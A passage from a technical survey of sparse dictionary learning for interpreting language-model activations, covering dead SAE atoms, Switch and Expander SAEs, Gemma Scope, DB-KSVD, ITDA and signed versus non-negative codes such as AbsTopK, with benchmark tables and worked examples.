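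In dictionaries of tens of millions of atoms, some atoms that researchers count as dead may just respond to rare inputs. If an atom responds to something that occurs at random once in ten million tokens on average, it has a 37% chance of not activating during a ten-million-token test.

### Keeping atoms alive

The remedy that takes the least compute is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Each atom then responds to activations that point in its direction, so switching it on tends to reduce the error from the first training step. The two matrices can diverge afterwards. Gao et al., Anthropic, and McDougall et al. all initialize their SAEs this way.

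Gao and colleagues add an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which gives dead atoms a gradient. During training, an atom that has been silent for about 10 million tokens counts as dead. The method takes the error that the ordinary code leaves,

e = x − x̂,

picks the dead atoms with the highest scores (typically 512 of them), and uses them to form a reconstruction ê of this error. The loss then includes ‖e − ê‖² with a small weight, typically 1/32. Dead atoms thus learn to represent what the living ones miss, until their scores are high enough for them to compete. The scores are already available from the encoder's forward pass, so AuxK adds only about 10% to the cost.

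To test these remedies, the researchers trained dictionaries of two million atoms on GPT-2 Small with k = 32. Up to 90% of the atoms died without any remedy. With AuxK, the matched initialisation or both, the number of dead atoms generally fell during training after an early spike.

Resampling replaces dead atoms, much as Mairal and colleagues swapped unused atoms for random training samples, but it chooses the samples by their error. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) looks every 1,000 steps for atoms that fired on fewer than 5 of the last 256,000 samples. He points each one towards the largest reconstruction error in the current batch, sets its encoder row to match and resets its offset to zero.

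Anthropic had stopped resampling by April 2024 because its new training recipe left fewer than 1% of atoms dead. The team had also trained dictionaries of a few million atoms without trouble. These results on small models evidently did not generalize to Claude 3 Sonnet, where a dictionary of four million atoms trained by the same general method had 35% dead atoms.

A low count of dead atoms also doesn't guarantee a good dictionary. AuxK and resampling both direct dead atoms toward the remaining reconstruction error, which may contain noise as well as missed features. An atom that fits noise will still fire occasionally, so it isn't counted as dead.

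### Switch SAEs: fewer atoms to score

Once the other products are sparse, the encoder's dense product takes the most computation. Mudide and colleagues reduce it by dividing the dictionary among N smaller SAEs, or experts. A small linear map, the router, assigns each activation a probability for every expert. Only the most probable expert encodes the activation, scoring m/N atoms instead of m. The arithmetic and the memory for scores fall by a factor of about N, while the parameters and optimiser state stay the same size.

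Choosing the most probable expert has no useful gradient, so the method multiplies the chosen expert's output by its probability. This lets the router learn from the reconstruction error. An extra loss encourages an even split of activations among the experts, since otherwise a few experts could receive most of them.

The main tests used layer 8 of GPT-2 Small (d = 768) and 820 million tokens. Switch SAEs often matched the error of ordinary TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the training compute, but they needed more atoms to do so. When all the SAEs had 24,576 atoms, Switch SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK SAEs, though mostly better than ReLU and gated SAEs.

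Mudide and colleagues attribute the loss to duplication. If a feature occurs alongside features that belong to different experts, each of those experts needs its own copy of it. In Switch SAEs, 5 to 10% of atoms had an inner product above 0.9 with another atom, whereas no atoms in TopK SAEs did. Duplication increased with the number of experts and decreased with the number of active atoms.

The penalty also depends on where the activations come from. The results below are for equal width, with eight experts and k = 64.

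| Activations | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, Switch | Loss recovered, TopK | Loss recovered, Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, residual stream, layer 12 | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream, layer 8 | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP output, layer 8 | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.868 | 0.801 |

The loss is small enough on the residual stream to accept in exchange for an eightfold reduction in arithmetic, but it is much larger on MLP outputs. The study did not test whether duplicates interfere when researchers use the atoms to steer a model or trace its computation.

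These savings also exclude the compute needed to run the language model. For GPT-2 Small, collecting an activation from layer 8 takes about 110 million FLOPs, and a full training step for 24,576 atoms takes 226 million. Using 128 experts cuts the training step to about 2 million FLOPs, but cuts the total only threefold. The design is most useful for dictionaries so large that the encoder product dominates the total, which are larger than any in the study.

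### Expander SAEs: fewer numbers per atom

Mendoza-Smith's method makes the dictionary matrix itself sparse. Before training, it randomly selects s of each atom's d coordinates and fixes the rest at zero. The encoder is the decoder's transpose throughout training. A dictionary of m atoms then has sm learned values instead of dm, and computing its inner products with an activation takes proportionally less arithmetic.

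The name comes from expander graphs. In an expander mask, any small group of atoms touches almost as many different coordinates as it would with no overlap. Mendoza-Smith proves that if the overlap is small enough and each atom spreads its weight evenly over its coordinates, no two codes with k active atoms can produce the same activation. He presents the theorem as motivation for the design, and it does not cover all his experiments. For example, with k = 64 and s = 102 coordinates per atom, the theorem requires groups of 128 atoms to have little overlap. Without overlap, they would touch 13,056 coordinates, but the activations have only 2,048.

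The table gives the loss recovered at layer 12 of two open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, both with d = 2,048 and k = 64. The Expander dictionaries have 16,384 atoms. Two of the dense dictionaries have fewer atoms, so that they match an Expander dictionary in the number of learned values.

| Dictionary | Learned decoder values | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expander, s = 7 | 114,688 | 0.828 | 0.608 |
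| Expander, s = 30 | 491,520 | 0.894 | 0.707 |
| Dense, 240 atoms | 491,520 | 0.906 | 0.767 |
| Expander, s = 102 | 1,671,168 | 0.919 | 0.758 |
| Dense, 816 atoms | 1,671,168 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| Dense, 16,384 atoms | 33,554,432 | 0.983 | 0.958 |

The smallest Expander dictionary has 293 times fewer values than the full dense dictionary. It keeps 84% of the dense dictionary's score on Qwen but only 63% on Llama. Its reconstruction error on Qwen is 76% of the activation's length, compared with 49% for the dense SAE.

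Dense dictionaries matched to have the same number of values are a harder test. Expander SAEs beat them by 0.10 to 0.21 on the smaller Pythia-70M but lose to them on the two larger models, even though the dense dictionaries there have fewer atoms than the activations have dimensions. Mendoza-Smith attributes most of the gap to the encoder. Replacing the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit nearly closes the gap at s = 30, but at s = 102 on Llama it only reduces the gap from 0.115 to 0.082, so the encoder does not explain most of the gap in that case.

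Another explanation may be that the residual stream's coordinates have no special role, so there is no reason to expect a feature's direction to be concentrated on a few of them. An atom confined to 7 given coordinates out of 2,048 can typically reach an inner product of only about 0.06 with a random direction, so many atoms would have to combine to represent one feature. Ratings of the atoms by two language models fit this explanation. On Pythia-70M, atoms with 7 coordinates scored 2.8 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 3.6 for dense atoms and 3.7 for atoms with 200 of the 512 coordinates.

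All of these SAEs were trained on about 200,000 activations for roughly six epochs. SAEs are usually trained on thousands of times more data, and the ranking could change at that scale. For now, the main advantage of Expander SAEs is that they store a dictionary compactly, but they are considerably less accurate.

### Open dictionaries

Many research groups can't collect activations from every layer of a large model, so a lot of research relies on published dictionaries. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024) provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2's 2B and 9B models and for selected layers of the 27B model.

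Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-27b* page) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At each layer, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The standard widths are about 16,000 and 256,000 atoms, with targets of 10 and 100 active atoms. Four layers of each model also have residual-stream dictionaries of about a million atoms. Every dictionary comes in a second version, fine-tuned on chat data for the instruction-following form of the model.

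Two changes from the 2024 training recipes affect which atoms the SAEs learn. An added penalty on atoms that fire too often eliminated every atom active on more than 10% of tokens. The SAEs also use Matryoshka training, in which the first part of the dictionary must reconstruct activations reasonably well without the rest. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page credits Matryoshka training with helping SAEs detect more useful concepts.

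The release also includes dictionaries whose atoms can each contribute to the reconstruction at several layers, so the parameter count and the FLOPs for full matrix products both grow with the square of the number of layers. Sparse routines reduce the growth in FLOPs to roughly linear, but the parameters still have to be split across many devices. To shorten training, McDougall and colleagues started from finished single-layer SAEs. Simply joining these SAEs had produced many copies of the same concept, so whenever they selected an atom from an early layer, they ruled out its closest matches in later layers.

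Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has given fundamental SAE research a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues are also less interested in new SAE architectures than in large-scale circuit analysis and in using existing dictionaries to debug strange model behaviour.

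## Batched K-SVD and dictionaries built from the data

K-SVD refits one atom at a time to the samples that currently use it, without a learning rate or running totals. DB-KSVD, developed by Valentin and colleagues, applies this update to millions of language-model activations. An even simpler approach uses selected activations directly as atoms, with no fitting.

### How K-SVD updates an atom

A post by the Stanford AI Lab describes K-SVD as a generalisation of k-means clustering in which a sample can belong to several clusters. A pursuit algorithm first assigns a few atoms to each sample. K-SVD then goes through the atoms one by one.

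To update atom j, it takes only the samples whose codes include that atom and computes what the other atoms leave unexplained:

R = (Y_j − DZ_j) + d_j z_jᵀ.

The columns of Y_j are these samples, the columns of Z_j are their codes, and z_j lists their coefficients on atom j. The bracket is the current error, and the last term adds back what atom j contributes. (Valentin and colleagues print a minus sign before this term, which must be a slip, because it would remove the atom's contribution twice.)

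K-SVD then looks for the unit vector d and the coefficients c that minimise ‖R − dcᵀ‖². For any given d, the best coefficients are c = Rᵀd, and they leave an error of

‖R‖² − dᵀRRᵀd.

The best atom is therefore the unit vector d that maximizes dᵀRRᵀd, which is the leading eigenvector of RRᵀ and the first left singular vector of R. The update cannot increase the error on these samples, because the old atom and its coefficients were among the options.

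The two samples from the worked example of the online method show how the K-SVD update differs from the online one. The atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the samples are (2, 0.4) with code (2, 0) and (1, 1.2) with code (1, 1). Both samples use the first atom, and without it their unexplained parts are (2, 0.4) and (1, 0.2), which lie on the same line through the origin. K-SVD sets the atom to (0.981, 0.196) and the coefficients to 2.04 and 1.02, and the total squared error falls from 0.20 to zero. The online update left an error of 0.0016 because it kept the old coefficients, while K-SVD revises them along with the atom. K-SVD does not change which samples use the atom until the next round of pursuit.

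### What DB-KSVD changes

Standard K-SVD computes a singular value decomposition for every atom, and it must update the atoms one at a time because each update changes the errors used in the next. DB-KSVD relaxes both requirements and also limits how much data each round uses.

A full decomposition returns every singular vector of R, but K-SVD needs only the first, which is the leading eigenvector of RRᵀ. DB-KSVD approximates it with the Lanczos algorithm, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix. For Gemma-2-2B, RRᵀ is 2,304 by 2,304 however many samples use the atom, so the computation needed for the eigenvector search doesn't grow with the data. Forming RRᵀ does take more computation as the data grows, but a GPU can do that part. One more multiplication by R gives the new coefficients. If fewer than d samples use the atom, the smaller matrix RᵀR gives the same answer.

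DB-KSVD updates atoms in parallel by shuffling them and splitting them into groups with one atom per processor thread. Each thread updates its atom from the same copy of the dictionary and codes, and the threads exchange results before the next group starts. Updating all the atoms at once would be even faster, but Valentin and colleagues cite a warning in the original K-SVD paper that this may harm convergence. The risk comes from atoms that often occur together, since their separate updates would correct for the same error. With 128 threads and 4,096 atoms, any two atoms share a group only 3% of the time, and the next shuffle separates most pairs that do. Valentin and colleagues report that the grouping did not slow convergence significantly.

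The remaining change is to draw a new batch of activations for each round of coding and updating. This bounds memory use, but it also helped when all the data would have fit in memory. For the same computing time, many rounds on smaller batches did better than a few rounds on all the data, provided the batch size was roughly 10 to 100 times d. DB-KSVD codes each batch using matching pursuit with precomputed inner products.

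### Eight minutes or thirty days

Valentin and colleagues learned dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B (layer 12) and Pythia-160M with 4,096 and 16,384 atoms and k of 20, 40 and 80. Each run used 40 batches of 65,536 activations, or 2.6 million in total. Each time in the table is their time for one Gemma batch multiplied by 40. The DB-KSVD times are for a 128-thread machine without a GPU.

| Atoms (m) | k | Average samples per atom in a batch | DB-KSVD, 40 batches | Plain K-SVD, estimated |
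|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 20 | 320 | 3.6 minutes | 30 days |
| 4,096 | 40 | 640 | 7.2 minutes | 46 days |
| 4,096 | 80 | 1,280 | 3.75 hours | 74 days |
| 16,384 | 20 | 80 | 11 minutes | 34 days |
| 16,384 | 40 | 160 | 14 minutes | 60 days |
| 16,384 | 80 | 320 | 28 minutes | 120 days |

For the smallest problem, Valentin and colleagues report a time of about 8 minutes, which matches the time on their machine with a GPU. That machine was about half as fast as their other machine at this batch size.

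With 4,096 atoms, doubling k from 40 to 80 made the run 31 times slower, so at k = 80 the smaller dictionary took eight times as long to learn as the larger one. Valentin and colleagues attribute this to the width of R, because forming and searching the matrices becomes the bottleneck when each atom has more samples. Adding a GPU did not help at this batch size, but on batches of about a million activations the machine with the GPU was up to ten times faster than the one without. With the GPU, 40 such batches (42 million activations) would take about 3 hours for 4,096 atoms and 7 hours for 16,384.

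Valentin and colleagues extrapolated the 30-day figure for plain K-SVD from a smaller problem. It refers to the algorithm as published in 2006, not to the faster versions that appeared before DB-KSVD. A practitioner would otherwise use an SAE, so SAE training time is also a relevant comparison. By the rule of thumb of 6 FLOPs per parameter per activation, training an SAE of 4,096 atoms on the same 2.6 million activations takes 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. A GPU that sustains 10 trillion FLOPs per second would finish in 30 seconds. An SAE normally trains on hundreds of times more data, which would take the same GPU an hour or more. DB-KSVD is therefore fast enough to use, but the timings do not show that it is faster than an SAE of the same quality.

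### Benchmark results

Valentin and colleagues used SAEBench to score their dictionaries on six measures: loss recovered, automated interpretability, absorption, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and attribute disentanglement. With 4,096 atoms on Gemma-2-2B, DB-KSVD beat the standard ReLU SAE on everything except automated interpretability and one of the sparse probing results. It was also generally competitive with newer SAEs, except on automated interpretability. With 16,384 atoms, it had less absorption than almost all the SAEs. The results on Pythia-160M were similar, excluding attribute disentanglement, for which the SAE scores were missing. With 4,096 atoms, a Matryoshka version of DB-KSVD improved interpretability and reduced absorption but slightly lowered loss recovered.

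These are good scores for 2.6 million activations. The reconstruction measures that the researchers tracked during training had mostly levelled off after half that number of activations.

Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods may score alike because both are close to the theoretical limit for problems of this size. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. Both methods assume that activations are sparse sums of atoms, so both would miss the same things if that assumption is wrong. They could also score alike with different atoms. BeFOND clearly beat the SAEs on attribute disentanglement with a much larger dictionary, so at least one measure had room for improvement in another setting.

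A second test used two image models from Meta, DINOv2-S, which has 384 dimensions, and DINOv2-B, which has 768. The researchers took one summary vector for each of about 1.3 million photographs and learned 4,096 atoms from these vectors. They compared DB-KSVD with a TopK SAE, computing the codes for both by matching pursuit so that only the dictionaries differed.

| Model | k | Variance explained: DB-KSVD / SAE | Automated interpretability: DB-KSVD / SAE | Sparse probing, one atom: DB-KSVD / SAE |
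|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 16 | 0.801 / 0.749 | 0.796 / 0.781 | 0.833 / 0.907 |
| DINOv2-S | 32 | 0.875 / 0.812 | 0.817 / 0.723 | 0.851 / 0.915 |
| DINOv2-S | 64 | 0.942 / 0.866 | 0.803 / 0.694 | 0.861 / 0.924 |
| DINOv2-B | 16 | 0.765 / 0.747 | 0.804 / 0.794 | 0.846 / 0.924 |
| DINOv2-B | 32 | 0.817 / 0.794 | 0.802 / 0.797 | 0.893 / 0.932 |
| DINOv2-B | 64 | 0.874 / 0.833 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.926 / 0.942 |

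DB-KSVD explained more variance every time, but the SAE's atoms were better at detecting a single kind of object. When the classifier could use five atoms instead of one, the gap nearly closed, shrinking from 0.039 to 0.003 at k = 32 on DINOv2-B. DB-KSVD had evidently captured the information about each class but spread it over several atoms. This is a disadvantage for interpretability, where the purpose of a dictionary is to find each concept in a single atom.

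DB-KSVD's lead in automated interpretability is harder to interpret. The score covered only the 100 atoms whose coefficients varied most. A language model described the images that activated each atom most strongly, and the score measured how well the atom's coefficients on other images tracked their similarity to that description. DB-KSVD's scores barely changed with k, and Valentin and colleagues found much the same groups of images in the descriptions each time. The test may therefore mostly reflect a few dominant visual features that any reasonable method would find.

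### A memory of one batch

DB-KSVD makes a single pass over the data in 40 batches and carries only the dictionary from one batch to the next. The old atom influences which samples the pursuit algorithm assigns to it. Once the samples are assigned, the new atom depends only on them and the other atoms. The online method instead fits each atom to a weighted average over many batches.

This works as long as one batch contains enough uses of every atom. If the atoms are equally common, each one gets nk/m samples from a batch of n activations:

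m = 4,096, k = 20: 65,536 × 20 / 4,096 = 320

m = 1,048,576, k = 20: 65,536 × 20 / 1,048,576 = 1.25

A rough calculation shows how an atom's accuracy depends on the number of samples used to fit it. Suppose a feature accounts for 5% of an activation's squared length, and another 25% is unexplained and points in a random direction in each sample. With N samples, the inner product between the fitted atom and the feature's true direction is about √(0.05N / (0.05N + 0.25)). This is 0.99 for 320 samples but 0.41 for a single sample, where the atom mostly reproduces that sample's noise.

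If atoms were used at random an average of 1.25 times per batch, 29% of them would get no samples in a given batch and 36% would get exactly one. Rare atoms have the same problem in small dictionaries. An atom that is active once in a million tokens appears in about one batch out of 15, and the update then fits it to that one activation.

Larger batches would solve this but require a lot of memory. To give each of a million atoms 320 samples, a batch would have to hold 16.8 million activations, which take up 155 GB at four bytes per number. Carrying information forward takes even more memory than in the online method, because the natural summary for K-SVD is the matrix RRᵀ, and every atom has its own. At 21 MB each, these matrices would take up 87 GB for 4,096 atoms and 22 TB for a million.

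DB-KSVD also stores DᵀD to speed up the pursuit, and this matrix is as large as the online method's running total A. An implementation could instead recompute the products as needed, but the coding step would lose most of its speed.

### Do classical methods scale?

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave the size of the data as their first reason for choosing SAEs over classical algorithms. The Stanford AI Lab's post presents DB-KSVD as an answer to them, but the view that classical methods scale poorly persisted in 2026. Nelson and colleagues wrote that year that dictionary learning needs specialised optimisation methods that "fail to scale to the million- or billion-token regime". A survey by Barez and colleagues recommends K-SVD as a baseline and for small, fixed sets of activations, and lists slow inference among its weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues wrote that K-SVD often requires too much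 computation to be practical for language models.

The claim is wrong for millions of tokens. DB-KSVD handled 2.6 million activations in minutes. The online method, which Nelson and colleagues cite at this point, had already processed seven million image patches in its original experiments, although the patches had far fewer dimensions.

No one has published a run on a billion tokens, but the measured times allow an estimate. A billion activations make 15,259 batches of 65,536. At k = 20, DB-KSVD would take 23 hours on one machine with 4,096 atoms and 3 days with 16,384, not counting the time to collect the activations. That is feasible but might not be worthwhile, since the reconstruction measures levelled off after about 1.3 million activations and each update uses only the latest batch.

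The sceptics' objection about dictionary size is stronger. The published tests use at most 16,384 atoms, whereas researchers have trained SAEs with 16 million and 34 million. With a million atoms, DB-KSVD as described would need terabytes to store DᵀD and would fit many atoms to one activation or none. Barez and colleagues are also right that pursuit is slower than an encoder. They add that classical methods sometimes still learn better dictionaries, which is a good reason to keep these methods as a baseline at the sizes they can handle.

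### Using activations as atoms

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, build a dictionary without fitting any atoms. Their method starts with a few common activations and then goes through the data once:

1. Compute the code of the next activation by pursuit, using a fixed number of atoms.
2. Measure the squared error of the reconstruction.
3. If the error exceeds a threshold τ, scale the activation to length 1 and add it to the dictionary.

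Because the method works in batches, two nearly identical activations can enter the dictionary together, so it removes duplicates afterwards. The user sets the threshold τ rather than the number of atoms. A lower τ gives a larger dictionary and smaller errors.

Leask and colleagues describe step 1 inconsistently. Their text and solver pseudocode use plain matching pursuit, but the pseudocode for building the dictionary calls orthogonal matching pursuit. The choice matters for reproducing the method because the orthogonal variant usually leaves a smaller error for the same number of atoms, so fewer activations would cross the threshold and the dictionary would be smaller.

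The method adds whole activations to the dictionary, so a new atom can mix several features. In the two-sample example above, suppose the dictionary holds (1, 0) and (0, 1), each code may use one atom, and τ is 0.5. The sample (2, 0.4) has an error of 0.16, so the method doesn't add it. The sample (1, 1.2) has an error of 1, so the method adds it, scaled to unit length, as (0.64, 0.77). This new atom mixes the two underlying directions, (1, 0.2) and (0, 1), because the sample is their sum. The mixing should be much worse in a language model, where an activation contains dozens of features. If a feature accounts for 5% of an activation's squared length and the rest is perpendicular to it, the resulting atom has an inner product of only 0.22 with the feature.

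Each atom in a dictionary built from the data comes with a label, the text and token that produced it. This label removes the need to search for texts that activate the atom, but it can be misleading. For example, one atom in a dictionary for Llama 3.1 70B came from the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help, but it responded to offers of help, especially offers to help students, rather than to the word "a".

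### What ITDA costs and how well it works

ITDA reached its best performance after about 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs it was compared with needed hundreds of millions. Leask and colleagues put its training time at around 1% of an SAE's, but the difference was smaller in their own measurements on GPT-2 Small. An ITDA dictionary took 8 minutes on average and an SAE took 2 to 8 hours, depending on its size, so ITDA was 15 to 60 times faster.

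This took so little compute that a consumer GPU could build dictionaries for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 from a million activations. Open SAEs at the time covered models of up to 27 billion parameters. The dictionary for layer 40 of the 70-billion model has 17,939 atoms, so roughly one activation in 56 crossed the threshold. Collecting enough activations for a benchmark was impractical on models of this size, so the evidence that these dictionaries are interpretable consists of three atoms that the researchers say they picked by hand, for homework help, the word "How" and expressions of surprise.

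On smaller models, Leask and colleagues cropped the ITDA dictionaries to a fixed size and compared them with SAEs on SAEBench. On two Pythia models, ITDA generally preserved the model's predictions better than ReLU SAEs but not as well as TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, it did substantially worse than the SAEs. Newer SAEs also scored higher on interpretability. Leask and colleagues do not recommend ITDA where a good SAE already exists, but suggest it for models too large for SAE training and for projects that need many dictionaries.

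ITDA and DB-KSVD both code activations by pursuit and learn from one to three million tokens of the same text collection, yet DB-KSVD kept up with the SAEs on Gemma. Neither the small amount of data nor the solver can therefore fully explain ITDA's weak result on that model. The most important remaining difference is that DB-KSVD refits its atoms, which averages out whatever else was present in any one activation. A direct test would be to start DB-KSVD from an ITDA dictionary, instead of the random vectors it uses now, and see how much of the gap a few rounds of updates close.

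### Comparing models through their dictionaries

The labels also make it possible to compare two models, which is difficult with SAEs because their atoms are directions in unrelated spaces. Leask and colleagues build an ITDA dictionary for each model from the same text, then divide the number of labels that appear in both dictionaries by the number that appear in at least one.

They tested this measure on five copies of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium, each trained from a different random start. They used it to match each layer of one copy to the same layer in another, and the scores are the share of correct matches.

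| Measure | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| SVCCA | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Linear CKA | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Similarity to random reference activations | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| ITDA | 0.88 | 0.89 |

SVCCA and CKA are standard measures that compare the two sets of activations as a whole. The measure in the fourth row describes each activation by its similarity to a random set of reference inputs, so it avoids matching the two spaces directly. ITDA is no better than that measure on the small model but clearly better on the larger one.

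With all layers pooled, copies of the same model shared 56 to 59% of their labels, and GPT-2 Small and Medium shared 46 to 47%. The tokens that a sparse code reconstructs badly are therefore largely the same across models with different weights, and even different sizes. Part of this overlap may come from the text, because an unusual passage is likely to be hard to reconstruct in any model. The text alone cannot explain the layer-matching result, because every layer processes the same passages. That result shows that the choice of atoms reflects something specific to each layer. The atoms need not be features for this to happen, since a set of mixed activations could distinguish the layers just as well.

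## Non-negativity: do features only ever add?

An SAE can add atoms to a reconstruction but never subtract them, because its coefficients are never negative. The ordinary lasso, standard K-SVD and ITDA allow both. Whether to allow subtraction depends on whether negative amounts of a language model's features are meaningful, and the answer affects how many atoms a dictionary needs.

### Data, atoms and codes

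A method can require non-negative data, non-negative atoms or non-negative codes.

| Method | Data | Atoms | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 |
| Semi-NMF; SAEs with ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU | any sign | any sign | ≥ 0 |
| Ordinary lasso, standard K-SVD, ITDA | any sign | any sign | any sign |

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung made popular in 1999, approximates the data by a product of atoms and codes, neither of which contains negative numbers. Their product cannot contain any either, so NMF only suits non-negative data, such as pixel brightnesses, word counts and activations that have just passed through a ReLU.

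A method that requires non-negative activations doesn't suit the residual stream, whose entries take both signs. Barez and colleagues warn that preprocessing the activations to remove negative entries may distort their geometry. For example, storing the positive and negative parts of each coordinate separately turns the opposite activations (2, −1) and (−2, 1) into (2, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2, 0), which are perpendicular.

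In the residual stream, a sign constraint is meaningful on the codes but not on the atoms. The stream's coordinates have no special role, so rotating the space can change the signs of an atom's entries without changing the codes or what the atom represents.

Semi-NMF requires the codes to be non-negative but not the dictionary. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses it instead of NMF because the model's representations had negative entries, and adds an L1 penalty to make the codes sparse. With this penalty, finding a code is a non-negative lasso problem, as in Yun and colleagues' work on BERT.

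*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applied Semi-NMF inside MLP layers. Its algorithm alternates between solving for the atoms exactly by least squares and multiplying each coefficient by a non-negative factor, so no coefficient can become negative. According to Barez and colleagues, Semi-NMF has found features competitive with those of SAEs in small tests, but few systematic comparisons exist at large scale.

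### One axis, two atoms

The usual reason for non-negative codes is that a feature is either absent or present to some degree. A text can be strongly or weakly French, but it is hard to say what a negative amount of French would be. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) accordingly models activations with coefficients that range from zero to infinity. Valentin and colleagues likewise describe a code as recording the presence of each feature. Zero then means absence, so setting a coefficient to zero removes the feature.

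Other quantities, such as sentiment, seem to have a positive and a negative side. Suppose activations are single numbers and the only atom is 1. With signed codes, the activations 3 and −2 have the codes 3 and −2. With non-negative codes, the atom cannot represent −2. Adding the atom −1 solves this, and the codes become (3, 0) and (0, 2).

The same rewriting works for any dictionary. Let z⁺ contain the positive coefficients of a code z, and let z⁻ contain the sizes of the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Then z = z⁺ − z⁻, and

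Dz = Dz⁺ + (−D)z⁻.

The right-hand side is a non-negative code for a dictionary of 2m atoms, made up of D and −D. The reconstruction, the number of active atoms and the L1 penalty stay the same. Non-negativity therefore does not limit what a dictionary can represent, provided there is room for the extra atoms. Doubling the number of atoms doubles the memory and encoder computation in an SAE, and makes the matrix A four times as large in the online method.

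Opposite atoms also break the coherence condition. The inner product of d and −d has absolute value 1, so μ = 1 and the condition guarantees recovery only for k < 1, which excludes any code with an active atom. Nelson and colleagues count this as an obstacle to recovering a unique code. But coherence is misleading for non-negative codes. An activation that points along d has a positive inner product with d and a negative one with −d, so the two atoms are easy to tell apart. The codes (3, 0) and (4, 1) give the same activation in the example above, but the second uses an extra atom, so a preference for sparsity rules it out.

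### Opposite atoms in trained dictionaries

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) argues that the non-negativity constraint splits opposite concepts, such as male and female, into separate atoms or loses one of the two. Nelson and colleagues cite the paper as having found opposite atoms in trained SAEs, but it derives such pairs from the constraint and does not count how many occur in trained SAEs.

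*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It gives each pair of atoms a score that approaches 1 only if both their decoder directions and their encoder rows are nearly opposite. According to the summary of its results in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), SAEs trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 learned dense atoms, active on 10 to 50% of the data, and these formed opposite pairs. The pairs disappeared when the activation rule allowed negative coefficients.

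*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* also gives a theory of when such pairs form. It predicts one atom for a quantity that is absent more than half the time, and two opposite atoms for a denser one. The paper's experiments matched these predictions.

A short calculation gives the same threshold for an SAE with an L1 penalty. Suppose a quantity v varies along one direction, and the decoder's offset sets a baseline c. One atom represents values above c, and the opposite atom those below. The average penalty is proportional to the average of |v − c|, which is smallest when c is the median of v. If v is zero more than half the time and otherwise positive, the median is zero and the opposite atom is never needed. But if v is 0, 1 and 2 equally often, the average of |v − c| is 1 with a baseline of 0 and 2/3 with a baseline of 1, so the SAE does better with two atoms even though v is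 never negative.

An opposite pair is therefore weak evidence that the model represents a two-sided quantity. The pair may instead arise because a one-sided feature is common and the SAE learned a baseline in the middle of the feature's range.

A network may also store two separate features in opposite directions to save space, as Elhage and colleagues' small models did. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examined how SAEs represent such pairs in a toy model. In one case, the same atom was the best match for two features. It pointed along feature 1 and was active on every sample with that feature. It also pointed almost exactly opposite to feature 8 (absolute cosine similarity 0.9997) but was never active for feature 8. A comparison that ignores sign would count both features as recovered, although the atom detects only feature 1. Among the features counted as recovered,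 all those whose matched atom had no causal effect came from five such pairs.

With signed codes, that atom could have detected both features, with the sign distinguishing them. But it would then need two unrelated descriptions, one for each sign. Signed codes make a dictionary easier to interpret only if an atom's two signs represent one concept, although they reduce the number of atoms needed either way.

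### Keeping the largest coefficients of either sign

Zhu and colleagues derive the common SAE rules from the sparse coding problem. Each rule exactly solves for the non-negative code closest to the raw scores under a sparsity penalty or limit. For JumpReLU, keeping a positive score u adds a fixed penalty λ, and dropping it adds ½u² to the error, so the rule keeps scores above √(2λ). Removing non-negativity from the TopK problem gives their new rule, AbsTopK, which keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values. For the scores (3, −4, 1, 0.5) and k = 2, TopK gives (3, 0, 1, 0) and AbsTopK gives (3, −4, 0, 0).

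They trained SAEs on four language models with up to four billion parameters, using about 123 million tokens for each SAE. AbsTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU at most sparsity levels. It also had the best score for spurious correlation removal at all eight layers tested. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, it scored 0.27, compared with 0.20 for TopK and 0.22 for JumpReLU. It had the best sparse probing score at six of the eight layers. In one example, an atom had a positive coefficient on "man" and a negative one on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

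Every SAE in these comparisons had the same number of atoms. This favors AbsTopK if many quantities are two-sided, because one of its atoms can represent both directions, while an ordinary SAE needs two. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a signed gated SAE with 128 atoms to an ordinary gated SAE with 256. Their errors were almost the same (0.009963 and 0.009956, respectively), and both used about 9.2 active atoms on average. This is consistent with one signed atom replacing two ordinary ones, at least for small dictionaries.

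AbsTopK also did slightly better at steering, or changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations. On HarmBench, a safety test, it scored 0.4 to 2.2 points above the better of the other two SAEs at the four layers tested, and it reduced general knowledge scores less. This does not show that steering requires signed codes, because a researcher can set any SAE coefficient negative by hand, even if the encoder never produces negative values. The advantage must come from which atoms the SAE learned or which ones the researchers chose to edit.

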